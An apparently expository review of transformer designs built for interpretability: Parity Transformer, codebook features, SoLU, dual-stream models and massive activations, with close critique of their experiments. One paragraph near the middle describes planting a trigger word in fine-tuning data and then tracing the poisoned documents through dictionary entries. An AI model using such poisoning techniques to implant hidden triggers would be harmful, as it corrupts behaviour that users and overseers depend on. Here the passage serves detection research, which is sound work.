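When someone fits an autoencoder to a finished model, the later layers still read the original stream vector, including everything the dictionary missed. If the dictionary is instead part of the model, the next component receives only the sum of the active entries, so losing information the dictionary can't express raises the loss measurably. Mack and colleagues argue that features built in this way are the ones the model computes with, and so can't be artefacts of the tool.

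The argument is right that a component can't use a feature that none of the active entries carries. But an entry doesn't have to represent one recognisable thing, and the component might respond only to combinations of entries, much as a reader responds to words more than to letters. Only experiments can settle whether single entries are meaningful, and an early one showed that a model can get around a sparsity rule.

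### Hiding features in small activations

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the nonlinear function in the feed-forward blocks with one that makes neurons compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. If one neuron has an input of 4 and three others have 0, the output is about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), so a feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged. A feature spread over four neurons as (1, −1, 1, −1) shrinks to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06). This pushes training toward giving important features their own neurons.

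With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm right after the function restored normal performance. In models of up to 40 layers with LayerNorm added, raters who didn't know which model a neuron came from found a clear pattern in about 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

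The normalisation step also undid part of the competition. LayerNorm subtracts the average and divides by the spread, which turns (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) back into (1, −1, 1, −1). A spread-out feature can therefore pass through as small activations and regain its size afterwards, which Elhage and colleagues call smuggling. The raters wouldn't have noticed, because they saw only the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found that many more of the weak ones were unrelated to those words after the normalisation than before it. The sorting wasn't blind, but the researchers later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

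Performance fell without the normalisation and recovered with it, which is some evidence that superposition helps models predict text. The result also shows that a layer can look sparse without being sparse, so later designs set the suppressed entries to exactly zero.

### Codebooks of on-off vectors

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, went further and removed the strengths as well. They added a bottleneck to trained models at the output of each attention head or feed-forward block, just before the model adds that output to the stream. The bottleneck compares the output with every vector in a learned codebook, picks the *k* most similar and passes on their unweighted sum. Each code is either on or off, so weak activations can't carry hidden information. They then trained the models further to adjust to the bottleneck.

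Their clearest test used a small model trained on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. With one code allowed per codebook, single codes identified the machine's state with 97% precision on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Swapping in the code for a different state made the model predict as if the machine were in that state. However, this model made valid moves only 64% of the time, compared with 97% for the same model without codebooks. Allowing 128 codes raised this to 96%, but the researchers analysed the one-code model.

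They fine-tuned a model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Limiting each attention head to eight codes raised the loss from 2.41 to 2.74, which is slightly worse than the loss of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The codes were useful for steering. Switching on the codes for football in each head raised the share of generated texts that mentioned football from 7.5% to 95%.

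The method adds many parameters when the dictionaries are large. If each layer of a model of width 2,048 has one dictionary of 32,768 directions for writing and another of the same size for detecting, each layer needs about 134 million extra parameters. Across 24 layers that is 3.2 billion, more than twice the size of a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

### Directions computed from an index

Mack and colleagues' Parity Transformer, published in July 2026, avoids this cost by never storing the directions. Each entry has a number, its index, and a short calculation turns the index into a direction:

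$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathcal{R}(M\,\mathrm{bits}(i))$$

Here bits(*i*) is the index written in binary, and *M* is a fixed table of zeros and ones with one row for each coordinate of the stream. Each row picks out some of the index's bits. The function *R* gives the coordinate a plus sign if the number of ones among those bits is even and a minus sign if it is odd. The model is named after parity, which means whether a number is even or odd.

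A table for a stream of width 4 shows how this works. Index 5 is 101 in binary and index 3 is 011.

| Row of *M* | Ones picked from 101 | Sign | Ones picked from 011 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | − | 0 | + |
| 010 | 0 | + | 1 | − |
| 001 | 1 | − | 1 | − |
| 111 | 2 | + | 2 | + |

Index 5 gives the signs (−, +, −, +) and index 3 gives (+, −, −, +). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives (−, −, +, +), which adds up to 0, so the two directions are perpendicular.

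Some pairs in this small example are far from perpendicular. Index 2 (010) gives (+, −, +, −), the exact opposite of index 5, so the real table has to be chosen with care. The product of the patterns for 5 and 3, (−, −, +, +), is the pattern for index 6, whose bits (110) mark the places where 5 and 3 differ. The product of any two patterns is likewise the pattern for the index that marks where their bits differ. So if every pattern except index 0's has nearly as many plus signs as minus signs, every pair of directions is nearly perpendicular.

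Mack and colleagues used a table from the theory of error-correcting codes, which Claude Opus 4.6 had suggested to them. They prove that no two entries of the dictionary overlap by more than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d} + \frac{1}{d}$$

At a width of 2,048, the worst pair of directions overlaps by at most about 0.045, roughly twice the typical overlap of 0.022 between two random directions. Among 32,768 random sign patterns, the worst pair would overlap by about 0.13. The table takes up less than 6 kilobytes and can generate more than four million directions.

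### Searching from the top down

The model must still find which entries match the current stream vector, and scoring every entry would be slow, so the Parity Transformer arranges them in levels. The first level is the stream's own coordinates, whose values serve as their scores, so they need no calculation. The three-level version of the smaller model has 1,024 of these and keeps the 16 with the largest absolute values. Each of the 16 has 256 children among the roughly 32,000 entries of the second level. The model scores only those children, at most 4,096 entries, and keeps 32. It then does the same in the third level, which has about 131,000 entries, and keeps 64. In total, it scores at most about 13,300 of the 165,000 entries. The two-level versions stop after the second level and pass on 48 entries.

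The hash reduces the computation needed to score the children. A child's index is its parent's index with a fixed set of bits flipped. For example, flipping the first two bits of 5 gives 3. The child's sign pattern is then the parent's pattern multiplied by a fixed one, here (−, −, +, +). So the model can change the signs of the stream vector once to match the parent, then score all the children with one matrix shared by all parents.

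The designers fix this family tree at random before training. An entry could match the stream vector better than any other and still stay off because the search dropped all of its parents. The model has to learn to place its features where the search can reach them. When an analyst finds an entry off, the reason may only be that the search never reached it.

In early trials without balancing, as many as 90% of the entries stopped being used. Mack and colleagues fixed this by standardising the scores. The model keeps running averages of each entry's score and of its spread, meaning how widely the score varies. It then subtracts the average from each new score and divides by the spread. If two entries both have an average of zero, a score of 3 from the one with a spread of 2 becomes 1.5, while a score of 2 from the one with a spread of 0.5 becomes 4, so the second entry ranks higher. Under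 this rule, entries can be used rarely without falling out of use.

As a last step, the model rescales the reconstructed vector to the length of the original. A similar step in softmax linear units brought back suppressed features, but here the discarded entries are exactly zero, so rescaling can't restore them.

### What the bottleneck costs

Mack and colleagues trained Parity Transformers with 203 million and 1.3 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. Ordinary models of the same sizes reached about the same loss after 2.1 billion and 3 billion tokens. The larger Parity Transformer therefore needed 6.7 times as many tokens, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. The smaller one needed 9.4 times as many tokens at 1.47 times the time per token, so its training took about 14 times as long. Sparse weights require 100 to 1,000 times as much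 compute as dense ones. Storing the dictionaries instead of computing them would have made each token take 3.2 times as long as in the larger dense model, and a three-level version of that size ran out of memory.

The figure for the smaller model is probably too low. The researchers planned its dense counterpart's training schedule for 10 billion tokens but stopped the run early, before the learning rate started to fall. At the larger size, a dense run also stopped early needed 6.8 billion tokens, while a run planned for 3 billion reached about the same loss on schedule. With a schedule planned for a shorter run, the small dense model would probably also have needed fewer tokens, which would make the Parity Transformer's relative training overhead larger.

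Some sparse designs don't reduce performance. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced the feed-forward blocks with a huge pool of simple linear neurons, from which a gating network selects a tiny fraction for each token. At equal training compute, with models of up to 4 billion parameters, this did as well as or better than ordinary feed-forward blocks and mixtures of experts. The difference is that the selected neurons can still read the whole dense vector, so the design saves computation without discarding information. The evidence that the design is readable is much weaker than the evidence that it performs well. It comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories, in which tokens that used similar sets of neurons tended to be related, such as characters' names.

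### Scores against autoencoders

Mack and colleagues tested whether the built-in entries are easier to understand by comparing them with sparse autoencoders fitted to the dense model of similar loss. They used a version of the larger Parity Transformer trained with two extra loss terms, one that rewards entries whose activations vary a lot and one that rewards accurate reconstruction. This version was slightly weaker. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 26%, compared with 31% for the plain version and 29% for the dense model.

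The Parity Transformer scored 0.80 on sparse probing, a TopK autoencoder 0.79 and a Matryoshka autoencoder 0.77. These differences are small, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that dictionaries kept close to random directions lost only 0.03 on a similar test. The Parity Transformer's built-in entries had a lower label score than the autoencoders, at 0.80 against 0.86 and 0.89.

The Parity Transformer's clearest advantage was that it showed almost no absorption, the tendency of narrow entries to take over cases from broader ones. This makes sense because an autoencoder can learn to merge one direction into another, while the hash fixes every direction in advance.

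In the steering test, a language model rated how far each text had moved towards one of 100 target concepts, on a scale from 0 to 2. The Parity Transformer scored about 0.23 and the dense model with an autoencoder about 0.18, and the Parity Transformer's text stayed more fluent as the steering got stronger. Mack and colleagues suggest that later bottlenecks discard the unnatural parts of a change before they build up. Neither model was steered very well, since a score of 0.5 means "very subtle hints" of the concept.

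Causal interventions are the most direct test of whether the model uses its entries. Mack and colleagues took pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that", which lead the model to predict "she" and "he". They edited the active entries for the first prompt one at a time to bring the activations closer to those for the second, and counted how often one, two or four edits changed the answer. The Parity Transformer needed fewer edits than four kinds of autoencoder on all three tasks.

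The comparison favours the Parity Transformer in one respect, however, because a single edit could replace one active entry with another. In an autoencoder, an edit changed the activation of only one entry, so a replacement took two edits. Counting a replacement as two edits for the Parity Transformer too would narrow the gap, though it's hard to say by how much. One of the tasks, completing a year, also had only 17 to 23 usable pairs of prompts.

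In a last, more practical test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on text in which they had planted the word "confidential" after "deploy" in 1,024 places. They then tried to find the altered documents by comparing their active entries with those of a prompt that triggered the behaviour. The Parity Transformer's built-in entries did about as well as autoencoders trained separately on all 12 layers, although neither method was very precise. The Parity Transformer is more convenient for this task because the entries for every layer already exist when training ends.

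### What stays dense

The bottleneck sits in front of each feed-forward block and nowhere else. If *B* stands for the bottleneck, and leaving out normalisation, each layer computes

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(B(h))$$

Only the copy of the stream vector *h* that the feed-forward block reads goes through the bottleneck. The block adds its output to the original vector, which never becomes sparse. The attention heads and the unembedding read all 2,048 coordinates of that vector. Information could therefore travel from the embedding through attention heads to the prediction without appearing in any active entry. Mack and colleagues claim there is "no hidden channel" only for the feed-forward blocks, and an auditor couldn't extend that claim to the whole model.

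In the intervention experiments, the Parity Transformer's advantage was smallest on a task that depends mostly on attention. The task was to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with the name that appears only once. Mack and colleagues also tried putting the bottleneck before the attention heads. The loss was similar, but the entries were harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues review methods that make attention sparse. These methods limit how many tokens a head attends to, but the head still reads a dense vector at each one.

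*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) makes the stream itself sparse. After every layer except the last two, its models keep the 64 largest of the stream's 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates and set the others to zero, so the next layer's attention heads read a sparse vector. Because this rule acts on individual coordinates, as sparse weights do, it is reasonable to ask what each one means. In one model, coordinate 894 came to respond to the word "work" in nearly every layer. Increasing it made the model turn the opening of a fairy tale into a story about a power plant.

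This hurt performance substantially. With 24 layers and a width of 2,048, the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rose from 9.3 to 11.6, about the same as a dense model half as wide. Takahashi and colleagues describe the sparse models' accuracy on other benchmarks as competitive, but on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it fell from 64% to 33%, not far above guessing. The design also limits each layer to a dictionary of at most 2,048 entries, compared with more than 30,000 in the Parity Transformer.

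### Does the choice of dictionary matter?

Mack and colleagues did not choose the Parity Transformer's directions to match anything in language. They hypothesize that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions will produce interpretable features if a model has to pass its activations through that set sparsely. This is plausible because the model learns its writing matrices. If a feature for French is useful, training can assign it to any available direction, so the exact directions shouldn't matter much as long as there are many of them and they barely overlap.

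That is very different from fitting a random dictionary to a finished model, whose features already have directions that a random dictionary will mostly miss. But near-random dictionaries score almost as highly as ordinary ones on the standard tests, so the Parity Transformer's respectable scores are weak evidence about whether any dictionary would work.

The word "any" also seems too strong given Mack and colleagues' own trials. The same dictionary gave less interpretable entries when they put it before attention, and the extra loss terms improved the probing and label scores. So the position of the bottleneck and the training objective matter too. A more direct test would be to train several models that differ only in their dictionaries, including one with learned directions, and compare them.

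Mack and colleagues also found that the positive and negative activations of a single entry usually stand for unrelated things, so the bottleneck didn't by itself give each entry one meaning. This looks like small-scale superposition, since a signed entry lets the model store two features in opposite directions, as the toy networks did. The researchers sensibly count each entry as two, one for each sign, and Goodfire's audits of neurons also treat a neuron's two poles separately.

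If the sign of an entry can separate two meanings, its strength might too. The choice of 16 coordinates out of 2,048 and 32 entries out of 32,768 can carry at most about 494 bits, while the strengths of those 48 entries, at 16 bits each, could carry up to 768. Both figures are tiny compared with the 32,768 bits of the dense vector, but more than half of the capacity is in the strengths, which short labels usually leave out. Given the experience with softmax linear units, it would be worth checking whether an entry's weak activations mean the same as its strong ones. Codebook features have no strengths, so this question doesn't arise, but the bottleneck then has to be tighter or use more codes.

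### A model for testing the tools

In their Sparse Transformer, published in October 2026, Korznikov and colleagues instead make the feed-forward neurons sparse. Each feed-forward block keeps only its *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The stream is dense, and so is everything the neurons and attention heads read from it. They trained a five-layer model with a stream of width 256 on TinyStories. In the main version, 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any token.

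| Model | Neurons per layer | Label score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, 8 active | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Most of the improvement comes from sparsity and only a little from width. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss follows a simple formula based on the layer's width and the number of active neurons. By this formula, making the layer 2.3 times wider roughly offsets the increase in loss from cutting the active neurons from 64 to 8. If that held in large models, very sparse neurons would be practical, but the formula comes from models that write stories for small children.

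The researchers also looked for circuits behind single predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 98%. Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability when the others are set to zero. They include one that responds to hunger and several that promote verbs. Over 16 such prompts, the median circuit had 12 neurons. Some of the circuits were sufficient for the prediction but not necessary. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left 90% of the probability in place, so other neurons must also have been able to produce the prediction.

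The Sparse Transformer is mainly meant for testing whether a tool can find a model's true features. An ordinary model can't be used for this because nobody knows its true features. In the Sparse Transformer, the output of a feed-forward block is by construction a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a sparse autoencoder to the output of the middle layer, with the correct number of entries and sparsity. They also trained a transcoder on the same block, then searched each dictionary for the best match to every true vector.

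The transcoder's matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true vectors, compared with 0.47 for the autoencoder's and about 0.24 expected from random directions. The autoencoder did poorly even though the data fitted its assumptions perfectly, and its result stayed poor when the researchers changed the sparsity level and the type of autoencoder. A likely reason is that many dictionaries can rebuild the same outputs, while the transcoder must also get right which inputs activate each vector. The test favours transcoders because the block being imitated has almost the same form as a transcoder, which may not be true of a dense block in an ordinary model.

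In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy the sparse layer of 8,192. Each sparse neuron was spread mainly over about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon", which have no obvious connection. Superposition should produce such mixtures, which are harder to explain by Cammarata's account, in which a neuron groups things that the network treats as similar. But the dense layer had to mix sparse neurons because it was trained to copy a layer that already had eight times as many specialised neurons. The experiment doesn't show whether a dense model trained directly on text imitates a wider sparse one in the same way.

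## Training experiments that split the stream into separate channels

Sparse weights and sparse activations limit how much each component can read or write. Researchers can also leave the vectors dense and limit which parts of the stream each component can write to. If only feed-forward blocks can write to one part, an analyst who finds information there knows that a feed-forward block computed it, without having to fit a dictionary or run an ablation.

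### A slot for every head

In the models that Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained for *Learning Transformer Programs*, each attention head writes to its own new block of coordinates at the end of the stream, so no later component can change what it wrote. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would need 146 blocks, two for the input and one for each head. Each head reads exactly one block for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values, and these choices are learned during training.

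Limiting what each head can read restricts a model more than giving each head a separate block. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, show that any attention-only transformer can be rewritten so that each head writes to its own block, as long as later heads can read every block. The rewritten model computes the same function, so separate blocks alone don't restrict what a model can compute.

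Separate channels can make a transformer's weights easier to read. Nichani and colleagues trained small transformers whose heads append their outputs to the stream. In the training sequences, each token depended on a particular earlier one, according to a fixed hidden pattern. Nearly all the weights outside three blocks stayed small, and one of those blocks became a copy of the hidden pattern. The method doesn't scale, because each head's output is a transformed copy of the whole stream. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the stream would become about 23 trillion times wider.

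### Two streams instead of one

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, use only two channels. Leaving out normalisation, an ordinary layer computes

$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attn}(h,\,h), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(h)$$

Here the first argument of Attn supplies the queries and keys, which determine where a head looks, and the second supplies the values, which are what it copies. The Dual-Stream Transformer keeps two vectors of full width at each position. The token stream *x_t* starts as the token's embedding and the context stream *x_e* starts at zero:

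$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attn}(x_t + x_e,\; x_t), \qquad x_e \leftarrow x_e + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t + x_e)$$

Only attention writes to the token stream, and only the feed-forward blocks write to the context stream. After the last layer, the model adds the two streams and predicts the next token from the sum.

This design is closer to an ordinary transformer than it looks. An ordinary residual stream is already a sum, so we can divide its terms into two groups, with the embedding and the attention outputs in one and the feed-forward outputs in the other. The queries, the keys, the feed-forward blocks and the final prediction all read the sum of the two streams, as in an ordinary model. The difference is that the values come from the token stream alone.

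Suppose a feed-forward block retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan". In an ordinary model, a later head can copy "basketball" to the end of the sentence. In the Dual-Stream Transformer, that head can copy only what the token stream holds at "Jordan", which is the word's embedding and whatever earlier heads brought there. The model can still use "basketball" to decide how strongly to attend to "Jordan", because queries and keys read both streams. So the token stream contains only mixtures of token embeddings that the heads have transformed, but the proportions can depend on anything the model has computed.

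### What the mixing rules cost

Kerce and Fox also control how much the heads mix with each other. They divide each vector into slices, one per head, and try three kinds of matrix for the values, the attention outputs and the feed-forward blocks. An independent matrix transforms each slice separately. A Kronecker matrix makes each new slice a weighted sum of the old ones, with a single weight for each pair of heads. A dense matrix, the usual kind, lets every entry of the new vector depend on every entry of the old one. For a width of 512 and eight heads, these matrices have 32,768, 64 and 262,144 weights respectively.

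Kronecker and independent matrices restrict the model in different ways, since an independent matrix can rearrange the numbers inside a slice and a Kronecker matrix can't. So the paper's ranking of the three kinds, in which each can do whatever the ones below it can, isn't quite right.

The models have six layers, and the training text is school material on mathematics, science and reading. The paper gives their size as 29 million parameters in some places and about 23 million in another.

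| Attention matrices | Feed-forward matrices | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The model in the first row already has two streams, so it isn't an ordinary transformer. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, or about 3%. That comparison used a larger vocabulary and a shorter training run, so the two increases can't simply be added. Still, the Kronecker version that Kerce and Fox recommend probably raises the loss by around 6% in total. A difference of a few per cent can correspond to a lot of training, as it did in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model.

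The differences between the rows may also be smaller than the noise. Elsewhere in the paper, a Kronecker model with six heads, the same vocabulary and the same number of passes over the data has a loss of 2.84, not 2.48. That gap is larger than the gap between any two rows of the table.

In return, the Kronecker version provides a table of 36 numbers for each matrix, showing how strongly each of the six heads passes content to each of the others. One head exchanged content with many of the rest, and the weights grew to about 3.5 in the last layers. The table does not show what the content is about.

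Kerce and Fox also multiplied the attention scores by 16 in trained models, which makes each head attend to almost a single token. The loss rose by 16% with Kronecker mixing, 20% with dense mixing and 27% with independent mixing. They interpret these results as a sign that the models learned discrete algorithms. The results are weak evidence in favor of restricting the mixing, since the loss also rose fairly little with dense mixing and rose most with independent mixing, which isolates the heads most.

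### Removing one stream

To check that the two streams do different work, Kerce and Fox removed one of them at a time from a trained model and, without retraining, measured the loss on held-out text. Without the token stream, the loss rose 36%, from 2.85 to 3.89, which nearly triples the perplexity. Without the context stream, it rose 9.5%, to 3.12, which raises the perplexity by about a third.

The researchers probably removed the token stream only late in the network. If the stream were empty from the start, the model would receive no information about the text, and a loss of 3.89 seems too low for that. In a third test, they replaced the token stream with the embeddings of random words, which raised the loss by 28%. They describe this as worse than removing the stream, but by their figures the loss rose less. This weakens their evidence that the model depends on the particular structure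 the stream has learned.

The experiment also lacks a control. The terms of an ordinary stream can be sorted into the same two groups, so the researchers could have removed each group from an ordinary transformer. If the loss had risen by about 36% and 9.5% there too, those figures would reflect how transformers usually divide computation between the two groups rather than an effect of the split.

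### A token stream that never changes

In a companion paper, also from March 2026, Kerce and Fox (2026), in *Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence*, let nothing write to the token stream. It stays equal to the original embedding in every layer, and the attention heads write to the context stream along with the feed-forward blocks:

$$x_e \leftarrow x_e + \mathrm{Attn}(x_t + x_e,\; x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t + x_e)$$

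They call this the Late Fusion Architecture because the model stores the two streams separately and merges them only at the output. The name is a little misleading, because every layer still reads the sum of the streams, though the model never writes that sum back.

In an ordinary model, a head in a late layer that attends to "Jordan" may be copying information that earlier layers gathered there from the rest of the text. The most useful guarantee of the Late Fusion Architecture is that the head can copy only the embedding of "Jordan". The attention weights therefore show which words the head's output came from, though not why the head attended to them.

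The researchers trained four models on TinyStories, each with six layers, six heads and a width of 384.

| Model | Attention | Feed-forward | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Dense | Dense | 22.2 million | 1.811 |
| Frozen token stream | Dense | Dense | 21.2 million | 1.840 |
| Late Fusion Architecture | Independent | Dense | 18.5 million | 1.906 |
| Frozen, fully independent | Independent | Independent | 13.4 million | 2.102 |

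Freezing the token stream raised the loss by only 1.6%. The Late Fusion Architecture's loss was 5.2% higher than the standard model's, and the fully independent version's was 16% higher. The constrained models also have fewer parameters, which may explain some of the increase.

### Measuring dependence on position

Kerce and Fox wanted the Late Fusion Architecture to handle word order in heads that an analyst could find and switch off without damaging the model's grasp of meaning. To find such heads, they used pairs of passages like "Tim saw a key and a box. He used it" and "Tim saw a box and a key. He used it". In both, "it" should refer to the key. For each head, they measured the attention α from "it" to the right noun and calculated

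$$\mathrm{PDS} = \left|\,\overline{\alpha}_{\text{noun last}} - \overline{\alpha}_{\text{noun first}}\,\right|$$

PDS stands for Token-Position Dependence Score. The bars denote averages over the pairs. If a head gives the correct noun 0.45 of its attention on average when that noun comes last and 0.20 when it comes first, its score is 0.25. A head whose attention doesn't depend on the order scores 0.

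The highest score in the Late Fusion Architecture was 0.276, in the last layer. Kerce and Fox compare this with 0.058, the standard transformer's highest score in its last layer, and conclude that position remains a separate, visible signal in their design but dissolves in the standard one. However, a head in the standard transformer's second layer scored 0.19, so the difference between the two models is much smaller than that comparison suggests. The Late Fusion Architecture does have more heads scoring above 0.075 (seven, compared with three), and most of its seven are in the last two layers.

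It is also unclear whether a high score is good, because a head that finds the key partly by its place in the sentence is using a shortcut, and Kerce and Fox say they want to steer models away from such shortcuts.

They also tested how often each head gave most of its attention to the noun a pronoun refers to, in 29 cases taken from 13 prompts. The best heads in the two models did nearly equally well, at 48.3% in the Late Fusion Architecture and 46.9% in the standard model. The Late Fusion Architecture's five best heads were all in its fourth and fifth layers, while the standard model's were more scattered, so an analyst would have fewer places to look. The paper also compares these five heads with the same-numbered heads in the standard model, which did badly, but that comparison shows little because head numbers are arbitrary.

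In both models, the head that was best at finding the right noun also had one of the two highest position scores, 0.23 in the Late Fusion Architecture and 0.19 in the standard model. So the Late Fusion Architecture didn't put position and meaning in different heads.

In the last test, Kerce and Fox switched off the position-dependent heads and measured how much more attention "it" still gave to the tool than to the container. They report the change as Cohen's *d*, the change in the average divided by the typical spread of the values. It was −0.158 for the Late Fusion Architecture and −0.298 for the standard model. The paper's abstract instead compares −0.158 with −0.672, the result for the fully independent version, which they designed themselves.

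The effect on the Late Fusion Architecture probably looks small because the model had almost no preference for the tool to lose. Its average preference fell from 0.0058, about half a percentage point of attention, to 0.0008. That is a loss of 86%, compared with 66% for the fully independent version, which fell from 0.0201 to 0.0068. The test measures only where heads attend, so it doesn't show whether the model's predictions got worse.

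### Massive activations

The stream can also be split by purpose, with one channel for intermediate computation and one for the answer. Vemula tested this in June 2026 to find out why ordinary transformers develop massive activations.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they found at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 numbers in the stream for a short sentence. These were always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, whereas the large coordinates that Dettmers found are large at many. They also help to explain the single dominant direction that made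 dictionaries unreliable in Delisle and Tan's study.

Setting these four numbers to zero in one layer made the model's perplexity infinite and cut its average accuracy on multiple-choice tests from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, so the model needs the numbers even though they carry no information about the text.

These very large activations seem to work through normalisation. Suppose the first token's vector holds 2,557 in one coordinate, −1,507 in another and about 0.2 in the rest, which is typical of LLaMA2-7B. After normalisation, these become about 55, −32 and 0.004. Every later layer then receives almost the same vector at the first position, whatever the first word was. This is useful when a head has no relevant token to attend to. Its attention weights must still sum to one, and if they go to the first token, the head adds nearly the same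 vector at every position. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Models can do without massive activations if they have another way to do this job. When Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each head in a GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value to attend to, the massive activations disappeared and performance stayed the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. Normalising the output of each block as well as its input cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity, from 10.1 to 9.8. Letting each head scale its output according to the current vector cut the largest activation to 186 with no change in perplexity. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing normalisation entirely also eliminates the outliers, but worsens performance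 or stability. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that weakening attention sinks can help a model, but removing them completely hurts it.

Which coordinates hold the largest values is a matter of chance. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed, and no coordinate was among the three largest in more than one run. The Adam optimiser is probably the reason large values sit on individual coordinates at all.

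### A separate stream for the answer

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested a different explanation, that massive activations are a stable signal the model develops because the architecture has no protected channel. The ordinary stream holds both temporary results, which layers should be free to overwrite, and the answer, which has to survive until the end. If the explanation is right, a model with a protected channel shouldn't need massive activations.

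Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, has a scratch stream *D*, which starts as the embedding, and an answer stream *C*, which starts at zero. Each attention or feed-forward block *f* reads the scratch stream with a little of the answer stream mixed in:

$$y = f(\mathrm{norm}(D + \lambda C))$$

It then updates both streams:

$$D \leftarrow D - \beta_e\,(k^\top D)\,k + \beta_w\, g(y), \qquad C \leftarrow C + c\,P(D)$$

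The first new term in *D* erases part of what lies along a learned direction *k*, and the second writes the block's output. The β's set how much to erase and write. The gate *c*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the scratch stream to add to the answer stream, which no block can erase. *P* and *g* are learned maps. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from *C* alone.

Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters on educational web text and measured two things in the stream that each model predicts from. The outlier ratio is the average size of the largest coordinate divided by that of the median coordinate. First-token concentration is the largest coordinate's size at the first token divided by its average size over all tokens. These are the results for the larger models, which all had a perplexity between 55.4 and 57.7:

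| Model | Outlier ratio | First-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with queries and keys normalised | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Ledger Residuals | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Ledger Residuals, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The outlier in the answer stream was smaller than in the standard model but more concentrated on the first token. The sparsity penalty, which pushes the model to add to the answer stream less often, concentrated the outlier further and made the same coordinate the largest in 96% of layers, up from 58%. Vemula concludes that models rebuild massive activations in whichever stream they predict from, and that the activations therefore serve a function.

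The experiment is evidence against the idea that a protected answer channel makes massive activations unnecessary, but it is weaker evidence that the model rebuilt them. The answer stream receives its content from the scratch stream through *P*, which initially copies that stream exactly. The largest coordinate was number 22 in both streams, so the outlier may have been copied across. A stream that gets few additions also changes little from layer to layer, so its largest coordinate should stay the same for longer whether or not the model needs it.

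Another reason for doubt is that the standard model's concentration was 1.01, meaning its largest coordinate was about as large at other tokens as at the first. This pattern looks more like Dettmers' outliers than the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B. Vemula trained each version only once, and the 290-million-parameter models were probably undertrained, since their perplexity was much higher than that of the 160-million-parameter models (about 56 compared with 41).

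Ledger Residuals also did not give the attention heads a constant to attend to, which the model seems to need. The heads still read mainly the scratch stream. In the GPT-2 experiment, the extra keys and values provided that constant directly, and the massive activations went away.

### What a label on a channel fixes

Vemula set aside a stream for the answer, but it came to hold a start-token outlier unrelated to the answer. Kerce and Fox call their frozen stream a token stream in some places and a position stream in others, although it contains only word embeddings. In both designs, the label describes a rule about where components may write, so an analyst can use it to tell where information came from but not what it means.

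The context stream can hold facts, grammar and guesses about the next word in the same few hundred coordinates, in any direction. Kerce and Fox acknowledge that their design doesn't directly address superposition, so an analyst still needs a dictionary or some other tool to find out what the context stream contains. The rule of Friedman and colleagues goes further because it also limits what heads can read. A head that reads its values from one named block can't use anything else in the stream as content.

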